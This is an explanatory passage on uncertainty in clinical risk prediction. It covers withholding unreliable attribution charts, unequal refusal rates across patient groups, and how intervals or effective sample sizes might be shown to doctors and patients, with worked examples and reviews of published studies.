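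## When to withhold or change an explanation

If a developer knows that patient B's prediction is based on very few similar patients, the software could omit or replace B's attribution chart. But this helps only if uncertain predictions get worse explanations.

### Do uncertain predictions get worse explanations?

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne tested this in March 2026, in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They used four tabular datasets (wine quality, types of bean, varieties of rice, and the location of proteins in bacteria) and five kinds of model. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty was the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of a model:

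| Model | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20 bootstrap fits |
| Random forest | Its 100 trees |
| Neural network | 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout |
| LightGBM and CatBoost (boosted trees) | The trees of a separate random forest |

They altered up to 100 test cases per dataset by adding noise, deleting values or swapping values between cases. At each of seven strengths of alteration, they measured the average uncertainty and how closely the ranking of features by attribution matched the original. In most settings, uncertainty rose as the match got worse, with a rank correlation below −0.6. The correlation was often weaker for swapped values and on the protein data, which had only 51 test cases.

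These correlations compare averages at different strengths of alteration, so they mainly show that stronger alterations affect both measures. The check on images has the same limitation: for 100 photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was −1.0 for two attribution methods, which means only that average uncertainty rose and average stability fell with each increase in strength.

In a more direct test, the researchers sorted individual cases from the wine, beans and rice datasets into three groups by a random forest's uncertainty, took 50 from each group and added slight noise. The SHAP rankings changed least in the low-uncertainty group and much more in the high-uncertainty group.

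They then simulated withholding explanations, using 500 cases per dataset at ten noise levels. A ranking counted as stable if its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.7. The table shows the results of withholding the most uncertain half. The figures for all charts and for withheld charts follow from the precision and recall that Mikriukov and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Stable among all charts | Stable among charts shown | Stable among charts withheld |
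|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 74% | 55% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

The filter works very well for beans and rice, but in all three datasets most of the charts it withheld would have been stable. The test was also easier because it mixed noise levels. The uncertainty came from the noisy copies, so the filter could succeed partly by finding the noisiest ones.

Withholding half the explanations saves about half the computation. For a neural network explained with LIME, estimating the uncertainty takes 50 runs of the model and an explanation takes 5,000, so the computation is 50/5,000 + 0.5 = 0.51 of what it would take to explain every prediction. The remaining explanations were not always better, though. On the wine data, their average stability fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

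The software could also use a more thorough explanation method for uncertain cases. Similarly, *Selective Explanations* (2024) identifies inputs for which a fast approximate explanation would be poor and improves those explanations with extra runs of the model. But extra runs reduce only sampling noise. The SHAP values for the random forests above were already exact, yet the rankings for uncertain cases were still unstable.

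### A test of faithfulness

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect the model's predictions. They replaced the one to five highest-ranked features in each case with the training median and measured the squared change in log-odds. The change was much larger for the 50 least uncertain cases than for the 50 most uncertain ones. They concluded that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful to the model.

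But the uncertain cases may simply have had shorter bars. In a logistic model, resetting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the length of its bar. If one case's longest bar is +3 and another's is +0.3, resetting those features gives squared changes of 9 and 0.09, even though both charts describe the model perfectly. A fairer test would compare each change with the change the attributions predict.

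### What the result means for two patients at 4%

The variance of a predicted probability depends on the probability itself. Because of the factor p(1−p), used earlier for the effective sample size, the same standard error in log-odds gives a variance about 42 times as large at 50% as at 4%. B's variance is about 0.0009. A patient with a 50% risk and a log-odds standard error of 0.20, a quarter of B's, has a variance of 0.0025. The software would withhold that patient's chart before B's, although that patient has an effective sample size of about 100 and B has one of 41.

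Random forests can have a worse problem. If every tree predicts either 0% or 100%, a forest that predicts p has a variance of exactly p(1−p) across its trees. Two patients with predictions of 4% would then both have a variance of 0.038, however many similar patients the training data contained. The trees in the study could be 15 levels deep, so many of them probably made predictions close to 0% or 100%.

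Mikriukov and colleagues grouped cases by uncertainty alone and did not compare cases with equal probabilities. Their high-uncertainty groups probably contained more cases where the model gave similar probabilities to different classes. Such cases often have short bars, and a little noise can change their order. The study therefore shows that the filter can find more stable charts in a mixed set of cases, but not that, between two patients with the same 4% prediction, the one with less support in the data has the less reliable chart.

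The stability test would give the wrong answer for A and B. Noise of a tenth of a standard deviation typically moves B's bars by only 0.05 to 0.1, too little to change the order of +2.0, −1.5 and −0.5. A's bars are all 0 on the log-odds scale, so the same noise puts them in a random order, although A's prediction is much better supported. To study the 4% question, researchers would take only cases with predictions of, say, 3% to 5%, split them by the variance of the log-odds, and check how much their charts change when the model is refitted.

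### Choosing a different kind of explanation

In their July 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues proposed using both kinds of uncertainty to decide what to show:

| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | No explanation, and a message that the model lacks training for this case |
| Low | High | A counterfactual: a similar case with a different outcome |
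| Low | Low | SHAP values |

The researchers reasoned that where outcomes are mixed, SHAP values can differ a lot between similar cases, but a case with a different outcome is usually close by. They tested this on ten datasets of 150 to 596 cases, using a classifier that predicts from the seven nearest training cases.

Counterfactuals were closer to the original case where aleatoric uncertainty was high. When uncertainty was estimated from neighbouring cases, its correlation with distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. The estimation method itself produces part of this correlation, because neighbours with mixed outcomes necessarily include a nearby case with a different outcome. When uncertainty was estimated with a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

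SHAP values were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. Removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty strengthened this relationship on eight of the ten datasets with the neighbour-based estimate. With the random forest estimate, it strengthened the relationship on only four datasets and weakened it on five. A developer would therefore need to test the rule with the estimate the software uses.

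There is less evidence for withholding an explanation. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each threshold would reject, and show the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample that lies far from the training data on the two features with the largest SHAP values. This example is convincing, but they didn't measure whether the rejected explanations were worse overall than the others.

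Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, found that people don't necessarily dislike the explanations for unusual cases. They asked people who play and watch football to rate SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score. After removing unreliable raters and explanations that raters disagreed on, they had 718 rated explanations. They then scored several ways of identifying poor explanations by the chance that each ranks a good explanation above a poor one, where 0.5 is guessing. Distance from the training data scored 0.39, and the model's confidence scored 0.46. A separate model trained on other ratings scored 0.64.

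The raters judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves, which is different from whether it was stable. So a filter that removes unstable charts may leave in many that users find implausible. A low rating may mean that either the model or the rater was wrong.

The rule by Zhu and colleagues also needs adjusting for decisions with a low threshold. Aleatoric uncertainty is highest at a predicted risk of 50%, so a patient with a risk of 4% has low uncertainty and would get SHAP values. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is 5% or higher, a small change could alter the decision, and a counterfactual showing what would raise the risk to 5% might be more useful.

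### Setting the threshold

A developer can set up such a rule in four steps:

1. Choose an uncertainty measure that can separate cases with equal probabilities, such as the standard error in log-odds. Predictive entropy can't do this.
2. Define a poor chart, count poor charts among cases that the model didn't see in training, and set the threshold.
3. Decide what the user sees when the software withholds a chart.
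4. Record whose charts the software withholds, and review the rates regularly.

For the second step, the developer could fit the model separately to each half of the training data and compare the two charts for each held-out patient. A chart might count as poor if a bar longer than 0.5 in one version is less than half as long, or points the other way, in the other. (Each version has only half the data, so this somewhat overstates the problem.) Suppose that 70 of 1,000 held-out patients have poor charts, and that these are the results for three thresholds:

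| Withhold above a standard error of | Charts withheld | Poor | Sound | Poor charts among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 55 of 970 (5.7%) |
| 0.4 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 34 of 900 (3.8%) |
| 0.2 | 300 | 56 | 244 | 14 of 700 (2.0%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removes another 21 poor charts but also 49 sound ones. This is worthwhile if showing a poor chart is at least 49/21, or about 2.3, times as bad as withholding a sound one. Going from 0.4 to 0.2 removes 20 more poor charts and 180 sound ones, so showing a poor chart would have to be at least 9 times as bad. A hospital that considers it five times as bad should choose 0.4. It would then show A's chart, which has a standard error of 0.10, and withhold B's, which has one of 0.80.

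Staff time may also limit the choice of threshold. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting it so that the number of refused cases matches what people can handle. Their system withholds the prediction along with the explanation, which leaves the decision entirely to the user.

If the software withholds only the chart, B's 4% looks just as reliable as A's. The replacement should at least give the interval of 0.9% to 16.7% and the reason for the uncertainty, for example that very few past patients had a laboratory value this high. An argument for keeping B's chart, with intervals on the bars, is that it tells the doctor that the laboratory value raises B's risk, which is well supported.

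### Who loses the explanation

Charts will usually be withheld most often from people with rare profiles. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have a rare blood disorder, and that 30 of them are above the threshold of 0.4, compared with 70 of the other 950. The refusal rate is then 60% for patients with the disorder and about 7% for the rest. Because the first group has only 50 patients, its rate is uncertain (the exact 95% interval is about 45% to 74%), but the gap is too large to be chance.

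Most of the charts withheld in the example are sound, which weakens the defence that an unreliable explanation doesn't help these patients. Patients without an explanation may also find it harder to notice or challenge a mistake. If the hospital withheld 10% of the charts in each group, it would withhold 5 from the rare group instead of 30. About 9 of the 25 extra charts shown to these patients would be poor if the failure rate is the same as among all withheld charts (36%).

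A rule that withholds results more often for some groups than others can also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine how UK law applies to withholding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker. They argue that applying the same threshold to everyone may still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Their analysis concerns predictions, but a rule for withholding explanations could raise similar questions.

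Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show an uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it, though they say it is unclear whether warnings improve decisions. They also list recalibration and separate thresholds for different groups as alternatives to withholding. They recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the rule took effect, and whether the person agreed with the prediction and why.

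Monitoring refusals alone would miss groups for which the model is confidently wrong. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models refuse uncertain predictions on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the gaps between groups often widened. On one text dataset, refusing half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model refused more cases.

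A model trained on chest X-rays, for example, may learn to detect fluid around the lungs from the tubes that doctors use to treat it, and then miss the fluid in untreated patients. If the model assigns high confidence to these wrong predictions, the software would still show them and their charts. A hospital should therefore compare patient groups on both the refusal rate and the error rate among the cases shown.

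Jones and colleagues found that refusal helped every group when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. This training works only for groups that someone has thought to record for each training case. For rare profiles like B's, the hospital can at least use the record of refusals to see which patients' outcomes it most needs to collect.

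## Whether and how to show the certainty to the person who decides

The hospital now has uncertainty intervals for patient A's risk (3.3% to 4.8%) and patient B's (0.9% to 16.7%). It still has to decide whether to show them to the patients' doctors, and whether to show them to the patients. Existing tools differ in whether they show an interval. CRASH, an online calculator for people with head injuries, estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months for a hypothetical 54-year-old, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for head injuries, shows only the risk.

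### Arguments for showing it

Riley and colleagues, who describe both calculators, want developers to report how uncertain each prediction is. They give five reasons:

1. A single number hides how much the estimate could have changed with a different sample of patients.
2. Doctors and hospitals can judge how strong the evidence behind a decision is, and whether they need more.
3. Journals, regulators and guideline writers can mark a model down if its estimates are very imprecise.
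4. Wide intervals can reveal groups of people whom the training data hardly cover.
5. Patients may ask how sure the doctor is.

Much of this doesn't require an interval on the doctor's screen. A regulator, for example, can read about imprecise estimates in a validation report. Riley and colleagues also don't recommend telling every patient about the uncertainty by default.

In discussions with patient groups, members involved in a project on health data generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A representative of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects bones, recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival and now wondered how reliable that figure could have been. The representative wrote that an interval might have led to a different treatment and would certainly have left the family better informed, but accepted that some families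 won't want one, for instance if only one treatment is available. These conversations show that some patients want the information, but not how well people understand it or whether it helps them choose.

Banerji and colleagues made a similar demand in the title of a 2023 article, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes "knowledge limits" among its four principles of explainable AI. Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when confidence in its output is high enough. For A and B, the principle helps only if the developer's measure of confidence can distinguish between cases with equal probabilities.

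Reporting standards have been slower to cover the problem. *Effective sample size* notes that TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting prediction models, doesn't mention any measure of individual uncertainty. Its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, recommends checking how well a model works in subgroups. Riley and colleagues want individual uncertainty reported alongside the information TRIPOD+AI recommends.

### Arguments against showing it

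Doctors often explain a 30% risk of dying within five years by describing 100 people like the patient, of whom 30 would die and 70 would survive. The patient already has to accept that nobody knows which group she will be in. The biostatistician Michael Kattan objected in a 2011 article to adding uncertainty about the 30% itself, as did Gerds and Kattan in their 2021 book *Medical Risk Prediction Models*. They consider confidence intervals around predicted probabilities of limited use, mainly because of how people interpret them.

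But the two layers are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Disclosing the Uncertainty Associated with Prognostic Estimates in Breast Cancer*, by Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues, also treats these as separate. So the objection is strongest as a practical one, that the second layer may confuse people more than it helps them.

In *Technology and Medical Decision Making*, Kattan reproduces the instructions for one of his own early charts, from 1998, which predicts whether prostate cancer will return after surgery. The doctor tells the patient how many of 100 men exactly like him should remain free of the disease for five years, as a range from 10 below the prediction to 10 above it. The width is the same for everyone, so the range can't show whose prediction has less support. Near the ends of the scale, the range can also include impossible numbers. A man with a predicted 96% chance would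 hear that between 86 and 106 men out of 100 should remain free of cancer.

### When the options are fixed

Decision theory partly supports Kattan. Suppose the doctor must choose now between treating and not treating, and nobody can learn anything more first. As before, a missed cancer counts as 19 units of harm and a needless treatment as 1, which gives a threshold of 5%. The expected harm is

- without treatment: 19 × (average risk)
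- with treatment: 1 − (average risk)

The average covers all plausible values of the patient's true risk. Because harm changes linearly with risk, the spread of those values doesn't affect the average. Two patients with the same average risk should therefore get the same treatment, however different their intervals are.

A and B don't have the same average risk, though, because averaging over the uncertainty in the coefficients raises B's to 5.2%.

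| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Expected harm without treatment | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Expected harm with treatment | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Better choice now | No treatment | Treatment |

The software can do the averaging itself and display 5.2% for B, without an interval. If it displays "4%, range 0.9% to 16.7%" instead, the doctor has to do the averaging, which few people could do in their heads. The gain is small, however, since treating B reduces harm by only 0.04 units.

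A display could also show the share of plausible risks on each side of the 5% threshold. For B, 61% are below it and 39% above. Riley and colleagues suggest that a split like this may be a reason to look for more information. The split shows how doubtful the choice is, but it doesn't show which choice is better. B's average favours treating, because the risks above the threshold are further from it than the risks below, yet a doctor might conclude from the split that B probably doesn't need treatment.

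This calculation assumes that the patient cares only about expected harm. A patient who also dislikes being unsure of the odds might reasonably want to see the interval, even if it doesn't change the recommended treatment.

### When the doctor can learn more first

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, if the person uses it correctly. The choice that looked best beforehand is still available afterwards, and the evidence may reveal a better one. How much the evidence improves the decision depends on the spread of plausible risks, which their average doesn't show.

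Suppose a national registry has enough records to determine the true risk for patients with exactly the same features as A or B. The table compares deciding now with consulting the registry first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm when deciding now | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Expected harm after learning the true risk | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Value of learning it (before rounding) | 0.0003 | 0.27 |

For A, the registry is almost worthless, because the true risk is very unlikely to be above 5%. For B, it is worth using if its cost and delay do less than about a quarter of the harm of a needless treatment. That quarter is about seven times what B gains from having the right average on the screen. Vickers and colleagues, whom Riley and colleagues quote, make the same distinction when they write that decision analysis gives the best choice for now, but that someone who lacks confidence in that choice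 may need more research.

The argument doesn't extend to every kind of information. Suppose the hospital can instead offer a scan that detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. B's risk would rise to about 33% after a positive scan and fall to about 0.6% after a negative one, and the expected harm would drop from 0.95 to 0.19. But a patient whose true risk is exactly 5.2% would benefit just as much, because the value of a scan that is equally accurate for everyone depends only on the average risk. So the average risk has to justify giving B such a test, even though a wide interval is a reason to find out more about patients like B.

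In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. They suggest that an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might accept this as low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more information. If the 0.5% comes directly from the fitted equation, the 40-year-old has reason to worry, because his average risk is probably higher than 0.5%. If 0.5% is already his average risk, the upper end is no extra reason for a biopsy, though it could still be a reason to look for better data on men like him.

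### When the doctor knows something the model doesn't

A doctor who combines the model's prediction with other evidence also needs to know how much weight to give each. Suppose a specialist has treated 60 patients with A's profile and 60 with B's, and 6 in each group had cancer. If these patients are representative and were not in the training data, combining them with the effective sample sizes of 2,600 for A and 41 for B gives

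A: (0.04 × 2,600 + 6) / (2,600 + 60) ≈ 4.1%

B: (0.04 × 41 + 6) / (41 + 60) ≈ 7.6%

The specialist should treat B but not A, even though the model gave both patients 4% and the specialist's own experience was the same for both. Nobody could work this out from the two predictions without the effective sample sizes or something equivalent. When a doctor has other evidence, this is a better reason to show the certainty than a general appeal to openness.

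Showing the certainty can also lead the doctor to reject the model, which helps only if the alternative is better. Kattan reports that 24 clinicians predicted which prostate cancer patients would have a positive bone scan within a year. Their concordance indices, which measure how well they ranked the patients, ranged from 0.47 to 0.75, compared with 0.81 for a statistical model. These figures describe whole sets of patients, so the clinicians could have been better than the model on the few whose features were unusual. But a doctor who sees B's wide interval shouldn't assume that intuition will be more accurate.

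Falling back on a broader risk group also has problems. For another of Kattan's patients, a standard risk group gave a five-year figure of 81%, while a model based on his own measurements gave 24%.

### When the width of the interval matters

An interval can be wide without affecting any decision. Riley and colleagues' sample-size paper uses the example of the 10% threshold for statins. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because it is entirely above the threshold, while a much narrower one from 5% to 30% may not be, because it crosses the threshold.

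The same applies to their foot ulcer model. Its widest interval runs from 28% to 70%, but preventive treatment starts at a risk of about 6%, so every plausible value leads to the same decision. For people with an estimated risk of 13%, only about 5% of the distribution of their risk is below the threshold. If treatment were expensive enough to justify a threshold of 20%, the uncertainty about this group would matter much more, and the developers would need about 1,224 patients instead of 453 to narrow the interval to 15 points.

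A developer could therefore display the interval only when it crosses the treatment threshold. This would show B's interval and hide A's, and it would spare doctors many warnings that wouldn't change the treatment. But the threshold can differ between patients, as it did for the two men considering a biopsy, so the software would need to let the doctor change the threshold or at least view a hidden interval.

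In a later paper on survival data, Riley and colleagues say that developers either don't ask patients how much uncertainty they would accept or tend to ask after the model is finished. Their example is a model of breast cancer recurrence with a 20% threshold for considering chemotherapy. With 355 women in the training data, the average probability of an estimate falling on the wrong side of the threshold would be about 6%. Among women whose true risk is 30% or lower, for whom the decision is most sensitive, it would be 18%. Training on 920 women would reduce this to 12%. Patients could help decide whether that is good enough while there is still time to collect more data.

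### What happens when people see it

In *Effective sample size*, Riley and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that confidence intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk but can make them worry more. They cite a review by Politi and colleagues, which concluded that the response may depend on the person and on how the doctor presents the uncertainty. They also cite an international group that sets standards for patient decision aids and advises caution because such uncertainty may be distressing and hard to understand.

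The lack of effect on perceived risk is not necessarily a failure. A reader who understood B's interval perfectly would raise the estimated risk only from 4% to about 5%. The interval should have a larger effect on whether the reader looks for more evidence, which a study that measures only perceived risk wouldn't detect. The extra worry is a drawback, but it would be easier to justify if it led to a useful enquiry than if the patient had no further options.

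In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared confidence and explanations more directly. Participants judged from census data whether a person's income was above $50,000, with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence in each case helped them rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right. Feature attributions didn't have this effect, which fits the earlier argument that a bar chart doesn't show how certain a prediction is. Showing confidence still didn't make the final decisions more accurate, possibly because the participants had too little information that the model lacked.

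The confidence score in that experiment reflected the predicted probability, so it would be the same for A and B. The result is evidence that people can use a number for how likely the model is to be right, but it doesn't show that they can also use a second number for how well that probability is known.

### Comparing the formats

The table shows what four formats would display for patients A and B. The first three use the fitted 4% for both to make the comparison easier.

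| Format | Patient A | Patient B | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 4% (3.3% to 4.8%) | 4% (0.9% to 16.7%) | Studies suggest little effect on perceived risk and more worry |
| Number of similar patients | 4%, as precise as a rate from 2,600 patients like you | 4%, as precise as a rate from 41 patients like you | Proposed, with a call for testing |
| Verbal statement | Our best estimate is 4%, and it is fairly precise | Our best estimate is 4%, but the real figure could be quite different | Proposed |
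| Intervals on the attributions | No bars, and a narrow interval on the base value | Laboratory value +2.0 (0.6 to 3.4), and so on | None in the tests described earlier |

**Intervals** give the doctor the most information, because they show whether the plausible risks cross a threshold. The interval is for the long-run rate, so the doctor should say "on average" or speak of a rate. Riley and colleagues instead suggest telling a patient that between about 78 and 100 of 100 people with the same estimated risk will have a recurrence. In the same style, A's doctor would say that between 3 and 5 of 100 similar patients have cancer. But even if the true risk is exactly 4%, the number in a particular group of 100 will vary between about 1 and 8.

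A reader may also assume that the interval covers every source of error. *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) describes an experiment with 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, which varied the training sample, the modelling choices, and the way the data were measured or selected. Larger samples greatly reduced the uncertainty due to the training sample, but the uncertainty from the other sources remained large. Steyerberg concludes that nobody can quantify all the uncertainty, but he agrees that decisions made with individual estimates are better than those made without them. A label such as "range due to limited data only" would prevent some false reassurance.

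**The number of similar patients** avoids statistical terms. *Effective sample size* proposes the sentence "this number is effectively based on 55 patients like you" and says that researchers still need to test whether it improves communication. A patient can easily miss the word "effectively" and may think the hospital has records of 55 near-identical people, when most of the precision may come from patients who share only some of the features. The number can also be reassuringly large just because the predicted risk is very low, as explained earlier. Steyerberg tentatively suggests requiring a minimum of 10, but B's prediction would easily meet it.

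This format would at least correct the common phrase "100 men exactly like you." *Presentation Formats*, a page that accompanies Steyerberg's textbook on clinical prediction models, includes a script with that phrase and a warning that the effective number may be far smaller for some men. In his talk, Steyerberg changes "exactly" to "roughly" and puts a question mark next to the 100.

*Presentation Formats* also contains a chart that converts a man's total score into the chance that only benign tissue remains after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. For a score of 0, it shows a 13% chance, an interval from 7% to 21%, and the number of men with that score, 59. The interval uses the average standard error for these men, who may have reached the score in quite different ways. A and B would share a total, an interval and a number of patients on a chart like this. A developer who copies the design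 should calculate the interval from the patient's own features.

**Verbal statements** are the easiest to understand but can be too vague. *Effective sample size* mentions two wordings suggested by other researchers: "it is most likely that your risk is 30%", and a best estimate followed by an admission that the exact number isn't certain. If the software adds the same words to every prediction, they don't help to tell A and B apart. The developer has to link the wording to a measure, for example by using the stronger warning whenever the interval crosses the threshold. *Effective sample size* also mentions giving a number only when it is precise enough, which has the same drawbacks as withholding a chart.

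**Intervals on the attributions** show which feature makes the prediction uncertain, so they could help a doctor decide what to investigate. They can't replace the risk's interval, because they don't add up to it, and A's chart would have no bars. If a doctor sees only one thing besides the risk, it should be the risk's interval. The attribution intervals should be available to anyone who wants to know why that interval is wide.

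In May 2026, Steyerberg still listed whether to show intervals or effective sample size, and whether this kind of uncertainty changes which decision is best, as questions for further research. A hospital can test its own displays with cases like A and B by showing doctors the same average risk with different levels of certainty. Doctors would choose to treat, not treat, or consult the registry, with consulting counted as, say, 0.1 units of harm. Consulting is the best choice for a patient with B's interval but not for one with A's, so the hospital can score the answers. If 30% of doctors consulted the registry for B with one format and 40% with another, the study would need about 360 doctors per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
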